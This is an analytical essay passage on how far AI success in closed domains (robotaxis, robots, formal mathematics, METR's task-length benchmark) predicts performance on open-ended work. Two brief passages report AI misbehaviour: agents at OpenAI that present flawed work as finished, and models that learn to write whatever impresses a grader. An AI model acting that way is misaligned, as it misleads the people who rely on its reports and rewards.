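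In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer of MIT objects that Waymo keeps changing its vehicles and software, so old miles may be weak evidence about the current system. He also says the cars are not truly autonomous, because people help them remotely. Remote workers probably help the cars complete some trips, but they can have little effect on the crash record, since most collisions develop too fast for a distant employee to prevent.

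On city streets, Waymo's cars meet the human standard that Rapaport proposed in answer to Landgrebe and Smith. They do so without a complete description of the streets, which is strong evidence against step 4 of the encoding objection. But Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, where its cars had serious problems in 2026.

### Floods, cones and police officers

In April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, and the current swept it into a creek. The company recalled 3,791 vehicles, which meant changing their software. As a temporary remedy, it tightened the weather restrictions. Ferrell reports in *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* (2026) that the remedy also limited access to places where flash floods might occur.

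Closed freeway lanes were a harder problem to fix. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports at least 13 cases of cars driving onto closed highways in Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo stopped its freeway trips in May and gradually resumed them from late July. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's cars entered closed lanes eight more times between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, Waymo restricted the conditions under which its cars could use freeways, but three days later three more cars drove into a construction zone. Another car used the shoulder to try to pass police who were holding traffic back.

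California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles before it had a permanent remedy. None of the 11 closed-lane incidents that autumn caused a collision or an injury.

A lane map becomes inaccurate when a road crew puts out cones, just as Reiter's flight database gives wrong answers if a page is missing. In 2008, Urmson's team listed detecting when a road no longer matches its map as a next step.

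They had also written that driverless cars would need to interpret hand gestures. In May 2026 a Waymo car at an intersection recognised a police officer's signal to stop and obeyed it. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the recall documents, passing traffic then hid the officer, and once the way ahead looked clear, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. The software had not kept the order in force while the officer was out of sight. McCarthy and Hayes's telephone plan had a similar gap. Waymo finished updating its software to address the fault in November.

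Repairs do not always work. In late 2025 Waymo changed its software because its cars were driving past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. A year later the federal safety regulator opened an inquiry into the repair because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the change, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

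These situations were all foreseeable, since anyone listing the hazards of driving would include floods, roadworks, school buses and police officers. The failures show that even a listed hazard comes in many versions, and that a car can handle most of them and still fail on the rest. Because the hazards were ones anyone would list, the failures are not evidence that machines are helpless against things nobody listed.

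### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Most successful robots also work in narrow domains. Clark, in *Import AI 466*, points out that factory robots follow tight scripts and that robot vacuum cleaners succeeded because their designers restricted both the task and the machine. A general household robot cannot rely on a map made in advance, because every home is different and people move things around all day.

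The American start-up Physical Intelligence tested this with π0.5, a model it released in April 2025. The company collected about 400 hours of training data from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, but about 98% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, such as different robots and captioned pictures from the web. For each step of a chore, π0.5 first generates a short instruction, such as "pick up the plate", and then about a second of arm movements.

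The researchers tested the model in homes that were not in the training data, on jobs such as putting dishes in the sink and making a bed. They gave partial credit, so a robot that moved half the dishes scored about half. They trained versions of the model on different numbers of locations. Performance rose as locations were added, and with about 100 it came close to that of a model trained in the test rooms. This is direct evidence that varied training can make up for never having seen a particular room.

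The robot still made mistakes. Some drawer handles were unfamiliar and some cupboards were hard to open. Its arm could block its view of the spill it was meant to wipe, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly.

A successor, π\*0.6, followed in November 2025. It also learned from its own attempts and from people's corrections, which more than doubled its working speed on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures. It folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

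In July 2026 another start-up, Sunday, reported that its model ACT-2 folded clothes with a success rate of 99.1%. Clark gives a total of 778 successful folds across nine types of garment, which implies about seven failures. T-shirts and shorts were among the easiest. The robots did worse on more complicated clothes such as blouses, but succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Sunday attributes the result to a strong *base model*, the model produced by the first and broadest stage of training. It says that practice in the company's own rooms improves performance mainly in those rooms when the base model is weak, but that a small amount of the same practice also helps in homes the robot has never seen when the base model is stronger. This is plausible because a model that already represents sleeves and collars in general can learn from one corrected mistake how to handle many shirts, while a weaker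 model may learn only how to handle that shirt on that table.

The high success rate alone does not confirm this explanation. A direct test would give a weak and a strong base model the same practice data and compare how much each improved in new homes. The π0.5 results fit the explanation, but the experiments varied the number of training locations, not the strength of the base model.

An experiment by Anthropic gives a different kind of support. In August 2025 its model Claude Opus 4.1 could not get a four-legged robot to do a set of simple tasks, and people working with the model took 181 minutes to complete them all. In May 2026 Opus 4.7, working alone, finished every task in under ten minutes except moving a ball back to its starting position, which it failed to do. Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, so the gain came from more general progress.

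### Delay or impossibility

If open-endedness made these tasks impossible for machines, failure rates should level off despite more data and better models. If it only caused delay, failure rates should keep falling and the domain should keep growing. City driving seems to be a case of delay, since Waymo went from one area to 13 in six years, with far fewer injuries per mile than human drivers cause. Freeway driving is less clear, because Waymo has had to withdraw twice in one year and one of its repairs failed. A few months of trouble is too little evidence to tell a hard problem from an impossible one, but the strong encoding objection applied just as much to city streets, where it was wrong.

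The weak extrapolation objection holds up better than the strong one. Observers could infer very little about when driverless taxis would be common from six robots finishing a race on an air base, and people who thought the race showed that the problem was nearly solved were badly wrong. But the race did provide some evidence, contrary to the strong objection, because Waymo still uses prior maps, laser sensors and remote help, all of which the Boss team had either used or recommended.

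The length of the delay also depends on how much harm a mistake does. A robot that folds each garment correctly 99.1% of the time has about an 83% chance of folding 20 without a failure, and a failure usually means folding a shirt again. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have an injury crash about once in 265,000 miles, while a car that failed on 0.9% of its miles would fail about once every 111 miles. Household robots may therefore become useful for laundry long before they are as reliable as a driverless car has to be. Carrying a pan of boiling water past a toddler would require much more reliability than folding laundry. Sunday planned to lend its robots to families in the autumn of 2026, in homes where such situations can arise even if no test has included them.

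## Mathematics and training on checkable answers

Robots learn slowly because every attempt takes time and some mistakes do damage. In mathematics, an attempt requires only computation, a failed proof does no harm, and a program can reject it automatically. In 2026, AI systems settled hundreds of open mathematical problems, including some of the most famous. Their success shows how inventive a machine can be in a domain with fixed rules, but it is less clear how much of this skill carries over to other subjects.

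### What is closed about mathematics

A *formal proof* is written in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. In Lean, the best-known such language, the checker accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or earlier results by fixed logical rules. Once someone has picked a statement to prove, the task is closed in almost every way that chess is.

Such a task can still be extremely hard. If a proof takes 50 steps and each step has 100 plausible options, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to proceed. A proof can also introduce new definitions, and the right one may make a difficult argument short. Lean accepts any correctly written definition but does not show which will help, which leaves room for invention even though the rules are complete.

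Other parts of mathematics are open-ended. The checker cannot determine whether a theorem is worth proving or a definition worth studying, and a person still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Cohn (2026) argues that people who lack crucial understanding cannot even work out what they need to know.

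In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimated in October that AI made him about 50% more productive at mathematics, although it could often do in minutes what would have taken him hours. His work also includes thinking of theorems, writing and reorganising, and AI was still bad at some of this. If AI did a third of someone's work instantly and none of the rest, their output would rise by 50%.

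### Learning from marked answers

Developers teach language models to solve such problems largely through *reinforcement learning with checkable rewards*, which is trial and error with automatic marking. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used a typical version:

1. Take 512 mathematics problems with known answers.
2. Have the model write 16 solutions to each. It picks words partly at random, so the solutions differ.
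3. Compare each final answer with the known one, and give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. Compare each mark with the average for the same problem.
5. Adjust the model's parameters to make the words of above-average solutions slightly more probable and those of below-average solutions slightly less probable.
6. Repeat with new problems, here 200 times.

The usual formula for step 4 subtracts the average mark and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the marks vary. If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Because the procedure does not identify which steps made a solution succeed, the update also makes any pointless detour in a correct solution more probable. Over many solutions, though, useful steps appear more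 often in the correct ones, so their probability rises.

When all 16 solutions get the same mark, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will get at least one correct solution out of 16 about 15% of the time. With a chance of 0.01%, that falls to 0.16%. AlphaZero could start learning Go from random moves because one side wins even when both play badly. A language model usually first has to learn from human text until it can solve some of the problems by itself.

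The method suits closed domains because it needs so many solutions marked. In 200 rounds, the model wrote about 1.6 million solutions. An expert who spent ten minutes marking each would need about 137 years of full-time work. The marks also have to be right, because training reinforces whatever gets a good mark, including lucky guesses. Guessing the right answer isn't enough in a formal proof, because the checker examines every step.

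### Marking with written criteria

An essay or a piece of advice has no answer key, so developers try to extend the method by grading answers against written criteria. If a model is asked to advise a shopkeeper whose sales have fallen, the criteria might give four points for asking when the fall began, three for finding out whether there are fewer customers or smaller purchases, and three for warning against price cuts before the cause is clear. A second language model, the grader, decides which criteria the answer meets. An answer that meets the first two earns seven of the ten points, or a score of 0.7, which is then used in training the same way as a score from an answer key.

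The criteria make an open-ended task partly closed. An answer that asks about roadworks outside the shop gets no extra marks if the people who wrote the criteria didn't think of roadworks. Developers can add a general criterion, such as "raises a relevant possibility that the question left out", but then the grader has to judge relevance, and the model may learn to write whatever impresses the grader. The grader also marks the advice itself, not its effect on sales.

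The method can still work with incomplete criteria, as long as better answers usually get higher marks. Random marking errors tend to cancel out over many answers, but a consistent error, such as a preference for confident wording, trains the model in the wrong direction. The risk is greater for research, where the most valuable result may be one that nobody anticipated when writing the criteria.

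### What AI proved in 2026

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. He had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and believed that no arrangement could do much better than a suitable grid. The model found an infinite family of better arrangements. The Indian Express' *When machines do math* reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the construction. According to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews, the model combined existing ideas from several fields without introducing a new technique. The result is therefore evidence that the model can combine known ideas inventively.

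It was also a counterexample, as were most of the famous AI results up to August. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026) considered whether language models were especially good at finding counterexamples, but noted that they could also prove difficult theorems. The pattern had changed by October, when OpenAI released 372 results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classed only 21% of them as counterexamples.

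In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds from a smooth start. OpenAI's proof shows that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that thousands of AI agents worked in parallel for 88 hours.

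It is harder to say who invented the approach. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, accused OpenAI of copying their method. OpenAI denied that it had access to their work. Guillen (2026) points out in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that Buckmaster gave considerable credit to two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The proof shows that AI can carry out a very long argument, but it is weaker evidence that AI can devise one.

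The October release gives better evidence of originality. It included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems such as dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast method always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard, so probably no fast method can do it. Lean verified the proof before any human understood it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, compared the text to the writing of someone "on psychedelics" but said that it contains a completely new construction.

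People contributed little to most of these proofs beyond choosing the problems. The blogger thezvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that a single model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, and used an average of three hours' computing per solution. It produced results on about 9% of the problems. OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean proofs.

On November 20, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, developed with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, is that a certain function equals zero only at some well-understood points and at points on one particular line. This limits how far the number of primes below any given size can stray from the usual estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. By the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), checkers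 had confirmed that the proof was valid and that its formal statement matched the one in Lean's shared library.

In an account quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Their argument builds on one that the mathematician Stepanov used for an easier version of the problem, which depends on a property called multiplicity. Multiplicity is hard to find in the whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of operations known as theta lifts. Claude suggested how long the chain should be.

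OpenAI had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis in October. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that Jonathan Keating of Oxford found many familiar ideas in that proof, but at first glance thought Alpöge and Claude had done something completely different.

The 2026 proofs are strong evidence against the claim by Jaeger and his co-authors that mathematical insight is not algorithmic. Someone could reply that the insight behind the Riemann proof was Alpöge's, but a similar reply is much less plausible for Unique Games. The proofs also did not require a complete list of useful definitions or constructions. They do not show that AI can decide which problems matter, because people had posed all four problems.

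### Solved problems as a proxy for understanding

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medalists accepted that AI could solve major problems in many fields of mathematics. They objected to companies using the problems as a benchmark, because a solution is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding.

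Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of progress because it usually required new ideas. Other mathematicians then studied, simplified and taught those ideas, until students could learn them from a textbook. If AI companies rush to announce solutions without isolating the methods or citing earlier work, the number of solved problems can rise without mathematicians understanding more. One signatory, Hugo Duminil-Copin, compared this to being dropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*.

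The declaration is about the purpose of mathematics, but it also bears on extrapolation. A person who solves a famous problem can normally explain the solution, teach it and suggest what to study next. We can't assume that a machine that solves one can do the same. Kocijan and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about Winograd schemas.

Some mathematicians disagreed with the declaration's view of their subject. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, wrote that some mathematicians seek understanding in order to solve problems, others solve problems in order to understand, and neither attitude is wrong. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argued that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood, and that people can study a machine's proof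 afterwards, as they would a difficult human one. Such study had already begun with the Riemann proof, parts of which Alpöge himself did not yet understand. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that researchers were trying to turn the proof into shorter explanations.

Another reply is that these results already exceed what sceptics expected. In 2000 the mathematician Alain Connes called the Clay Institute's problems "totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. In January 2026 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, put AI at about the level of a contest problem. Alberto notes in *The Month AI Conquered Math* that the unit distance result made this estimate obsolete within four months. Gowers, whose group studies automatic theorem proving, admitted that the speed of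 progress had surprised them.

The declaration's signatories had conceded the point about capability, so this reply does not contradict the declaration. But it counts against anyone who treated such problems as beyond machines and then dismissed the solutions as mere answers. Tao had said in March that mathematicians valued the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure a proof would need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If he was right, Alpöge and Claude's proof contains one of these, even if nobody can yet explain it well.

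### Whether the skill carries over

Researchers can test transfer directly by training a model only on mathematics and testing it on other subjects. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 existing models and found that for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other areas. The training method seemed to make the difference, so they then trained Qwen3-14B in two ways on the same problems. One version learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, while the other learned by reinforcement from having its own answers marked.

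| Average score, % | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, coding, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks (conversation, following instructions, common sense) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved all three averages, while imitation learning greatly lowered the last. But much of the gain in other reasoning came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Such a large jump may partly reflect learning to give answers in the required form. Without that test, the average for other reasoning rose from about 37% to 46%.

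Cheng and colleagues found a less consistent pattern when they repeated the reinforcement training with two models, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests the same training data helped one model and harmed the other. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but not its performance on every test.

Training on checkable answers appears to mainly change which strategies a model prefers. Performance in a new subject would then improve if the strategies that worked in mathematics also work there, and worsen if training has suppressed the strategies the subject requires. On 240 questions, Qwen used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before training and 2.66 afterwards. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original. The original model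 may already have been able to use those strategies, because one it used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts 44% of the time.

Two other studies fit this explanation. In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026), Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues trained five models on worked solutions that shared either a topic or a method with the test problems. One method was the pigeonhole principle, which means, for example, that if ten letters go into nine boxes, some box holds at least two. Sharing a method helped more in all 40 comparisons, even when the topic was different. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, coding and science benefited considerably from training in other domains, while logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly through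 training on those tasks.

These studies show that some of what a model learns in a closed domain carries over to other tasks, but also that a gain in mathematics does not reliably predict gains elsewhere. The models studied were far smaller than those behind the 2026 proofs, and developers of leading models do not depend on transfer from mathematics alone, because they train on many subjects at once. The test questions also had easily marked answers, so even the successful transfer was mostly from one closed task to another.

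Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because these methods depend on grading many answers automatically, and no program can do that for wedding plans.

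## The trend in task length and what it is measured on

Much paid work falls between closed domains, such as formal proof, and open ones, such as wedding planning. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but not whether the program was worth writing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress on such work by the length of the tasks models can complete. This length has grown so steadily that forecasters extrapolate the trend to predict when AI will do months of work alone. The tasks behind these forecasts are closed in several respects.

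### How METR computes a time horizon

In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50% *time horizon* as the time people typically take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and computer security.
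2. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
3. An AI model attempts each task six times, usually with the same instructions and tools as the people.
4. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve gives the model's chance of success for each length of task, from nearly 100% for very short tasks to nearly zero for very long ones.
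5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the time horizon.

In a simple version of such a curve, a model with a horizon of *h* hours completes a task of *t* hours with probability *h*/(*h* + *t*). If *h* is 16, the model completes half of 16-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. METR also fits how steeply the curve falls, but its estimates for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of early 2026, were close to this example, at about 16 hours for 50% success and four hours for 80%.

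The horizon measures how hard a task is rather than how long a model works on it, and models usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

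Gary Marcus objected that a 50% success rate is a low standard. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, his response to the Mythos result, he pointed out that the graph does not show performance at 95% or 99% reliability. On the simple curve, a model with a 16-hour horizon reaches 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR has not measured the 99% level because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short. It expects a similar trend there because the trends at 50% and 80% are so alike.

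### From one hour to 27

The best model in the March 2025 paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and growth then sped up. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

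Going from one hour to 27 hours takes about 4.75 doublings. Over 20 months, that is one doubling every 4.2 months, a little slower than the reported rate. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because METR added new and harder tasks between them.

Changing the tasks can alter the trend even when the models stay the same. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to new testing software. The estimated horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for an early version of GPT-4. The estimated doubling time since the start of 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR attributed most of the changes to the tasks and to chance, and little to the software.

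The longest tasks are the hardest to time. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the times for the rest were estimates. For Claude Opus 4.5, the range of plausible horizons ran from just under three hours to about 12. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an even wider range for another model, from five hours to 66. Such errors are far too small to explain the growth since 2019, but they make its exact rate uncertain.

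### What is closed about the tasks

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can apply. The tasks therefore resemble chess in having a fixed goal and results that are easy to check, but they are less closed in other respects. A typical long task is to debug a complex system in which each repair reveals new problems that the model was not told about beforehand.

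The technology writer Nathan Witkin quotes other differences between the tasks and ordinary work listed in METR's 2025 paper. None of the tasks involves cooperating or competing with others. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. A shopkeeper, by contrast, has to deal with suppliers on a limited budget and cannot restart the month after a disastrous order.

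The people whose times METR records also know less about the work than an employee would. They have never seen the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. If a newcomer needs two hours to fix a bug because they first have to find the right file and understand it, METR counts the bug as a two-hour task, even if an employee who knows the code could fix it in 20 minutes. A model that can fix the bug has matched only 20 minutes of that employee's work.

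METR found in 2025 that models did worse on messier tasks, those less like tidy exercises. In a later study, models succeeded substantially less often when the researchers judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still be unusable, for example if nobody else can understand or maintain it.

METR compared horizons in different domains and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model might handle day-long tasks in one kind of work and fail at five-minute tasks in another. If the trends really are parallel, a low horizon in a messy domain would mean that models will handle long tasks there later than in other domains. However, METR could compare only domains that someone had found a way to score, so its comparison is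 weaker evidence about work that nobody can score.

Witkin draws a much stronger conclusion in *Against the METR graph*. He argues that the tasks are so contrived, and the sample of people so small and biased, that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

His criticism of the sample affects the level of the curve more than its slope. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. The slope would be wrong only if the error changed with task length. For example, if the testers' times were accurate for one-hour tasks but four times too long for day-long ones, two of the doublings since 2025 would be spurious. This could happen, since METR estimated most of the long times.

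His criticism of the tasks is more serious, but it does not justify "almost nothing". Records from inside OpenAI show that success at real work rose along with the curve, which there would be no reason to expect if METR's tasks had no connection with real work.

### Greenblatt's ranking

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, explained in the spring of 2026 why models had become so much better at some long tasks than at others. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) sets out his ranking, from the tasks on which models do best to those on which they do worst (SWE stands for software engineering):

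1. **Tasks that the model can check itself, easily and cheaply.** An example is rewriting a program to run faster while producing the same output.
2. **Tasks that developers can check but the model cannot.** For example, developers may ask a model to predict the outcome of an experiment whose result they already know.
3. **Tasks that are hard for anyone to check**, such as choosing a research direction.

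Greenblatt gives two reasons why checking matters. Companies can more easily train models on tasks with checkable results, as they do in mathematics, and use the results to guide development. A model can also check its own work as it goes, by writing tests, running them and fixing whatever fails. Tasks at the top of the ranking have both advantages, while those in the middle have only the first. Greenblatt thinks the gap between the top and the middle is much larger than the gap between the middle and the bottom, so he evidently considers the model's own checks very important.

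A model's time horizon can grow a hundredfold without the model making fewer mistakes, if it gets better at noticing and repairing them. Suppose a model makes, on average, one mistake per 100 hours of work that would ruin the task if left uncorrected. If it repairs none of these, its horizon, the task length it has an even chance of finishing, is about 69 hours. If it repairs nine out of ten, one gets through every 1,000 hours on average, and the horizon rises to about 690 hours. If it repairs 99 out of 100, the horizon is about 6,900 hours, or more than three years of full-time work.

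Greenblatt estimated a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. This is about 20 times as long as the horizon on METR's tasks, whereas he had expected it to be four times as long. In his own trials, models did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on each of two large software projects, although the code was low quality.

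He treats the need for new ideas as a separate obstacle. He also asked a model to improve something in AI research that people had already optimised well. The result was easy to check, but the model made only a few days' to slightly over a week's worth of progress. It spent most of its time on small adjustments and was bad at choosing which ideas to pursue.

Greenblatt's explanation supports the extrapolation objection by supplying a definite cause. Success at the top of the ranking overstates what a model can do at the bottom, because the checks it relied on at the top are unavailable there. The explanation does not support the encoding objection, because a model that tests and repairs its work does not need to foresee every fault, just as the robot car Boss did not need a concept of dust to get past a dust cloud.

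### Tasks that are hard to score

METR's November tests included some tasks from the bottom of the ranking. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

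Models are improving at the hard-to-score tasks too. METR's staff rated the best test designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". But nobody can calculate a doubling time from two such grades, because they do not measure the size of the improvement. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

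Researchers know the slope of the trend most precisely for tasks that a computer can score. This is a problem for extrapolation, because they most need to know the slope for other tasks.

### Success at real tasks inside OpenAI

AI companies can observe many real tasks because their researchers hand work to AI agents all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes using an AI classifier to judge whether the agents succeed. The report groups tasks by the estimated time a person would need and leaves out those whose outcome is uncertain. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

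A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), counted what agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The increase is good evidence against the strong extrapolation objection because nobody tidied these tasks up to make a benchmark. The successive models that raised METR's curve also got better at work people wanted done. The increase also counts against the strong encoding objection, since ongoing research keeps producing faults and results that nobody had listed.

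The agents' success rate depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis, and 43% for building research infrastructure.

This order does not fit Greenblatt's ranking well. Code is usually easier to check than a written summary, yet agents did better at communication, so ease of checking is evidently not the only thing that matters. The coding tasks may have been longer, or testing them may have required a large and expensive system. The classifier may also have rated fluent writing too highly.

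Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the increase may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If researchers learn which jobs agents are good at and hand over more of those, the success rate rises even if the models don't improve. If they become more ambitious and hand over harder jobs, the figures understate the improvement.

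The records also cover only the tasks researchers chose to delegate, so a 46% success rate on them does not mean that agents could do 46% of a researcher's job. In the September report, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. When OpenAI asked who came up with the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the researchers responsible for the first stage of its training credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights.

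Agents can still be very useful at that rate. In an OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. A researcher loses little when an agent fails if they can quickly recognise the failure. But agents often present work as finished when it contains serious mistakes, and finding those mistakes takes up some of the time saved.

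### Naam's 33-fold gap

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares such records with the benchmark trend. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which had published a similar chart for a single period. He calculates that the benchmark trend implies horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He argues that forecasts based on the trend are badly misleading about AI's present abilities and its future growth.

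Multiplying 16 minutes by 33 gives a benchmark horizon of almost nine hours. Naam derived that figure from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. METR did not measure it. The longest 80% horizon in the METR chart Naam reproduces is Claude Mythos Preview's four hours, 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. But Mythos Preview is older than the models OpenAI's researchers were using in October, so measuring those models might have shown a larger gap.

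METR and OpenAI also count human time differently. METR's times come from people new to the project, while OpenAI's tasks come from researchers in the middle of their own work. Naam notes that an expert might need as little as a tenth of the time METR's testers take, and argues that this cannot account for a 33-fold gap. It could account for most of the gap, though, since a tenfold difference would reduce it to 3.3-fold. Greenblatt had estimated in the spring that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks.

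Requests that nobody could fulfil also distort the measurement. Suppose that 15% of real tasks are impossible, too vague, or wrongly marked as failures by the classifier. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent then has to succeed at 94% of the rest. On the simple curve, a model reaches 80% on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, but it reaches 94% only on tasks a sixteenth as long, so the 80% horizon would look four times too short. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous and unsolvable tasks and for faulty tools, and says the remaining uncertainty does not change his overall conclusions much. But nobody knows exactly how large the correction should be.

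These objections suggest that much of the gap comes from differences in what the two sides count as an hour of work and as a success, and that the part due to messiness is probably well below 33-fold. They don't show that the benchmark trend describes real work accurately.

### Level and slope

For forecasts, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. If horizons on real tasks double every 3.6 months, as they do on METR's tasks, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, and real-task horizons stay only 18 months behind. If they take twice as long to double, the gap passes 100-fold within a year.

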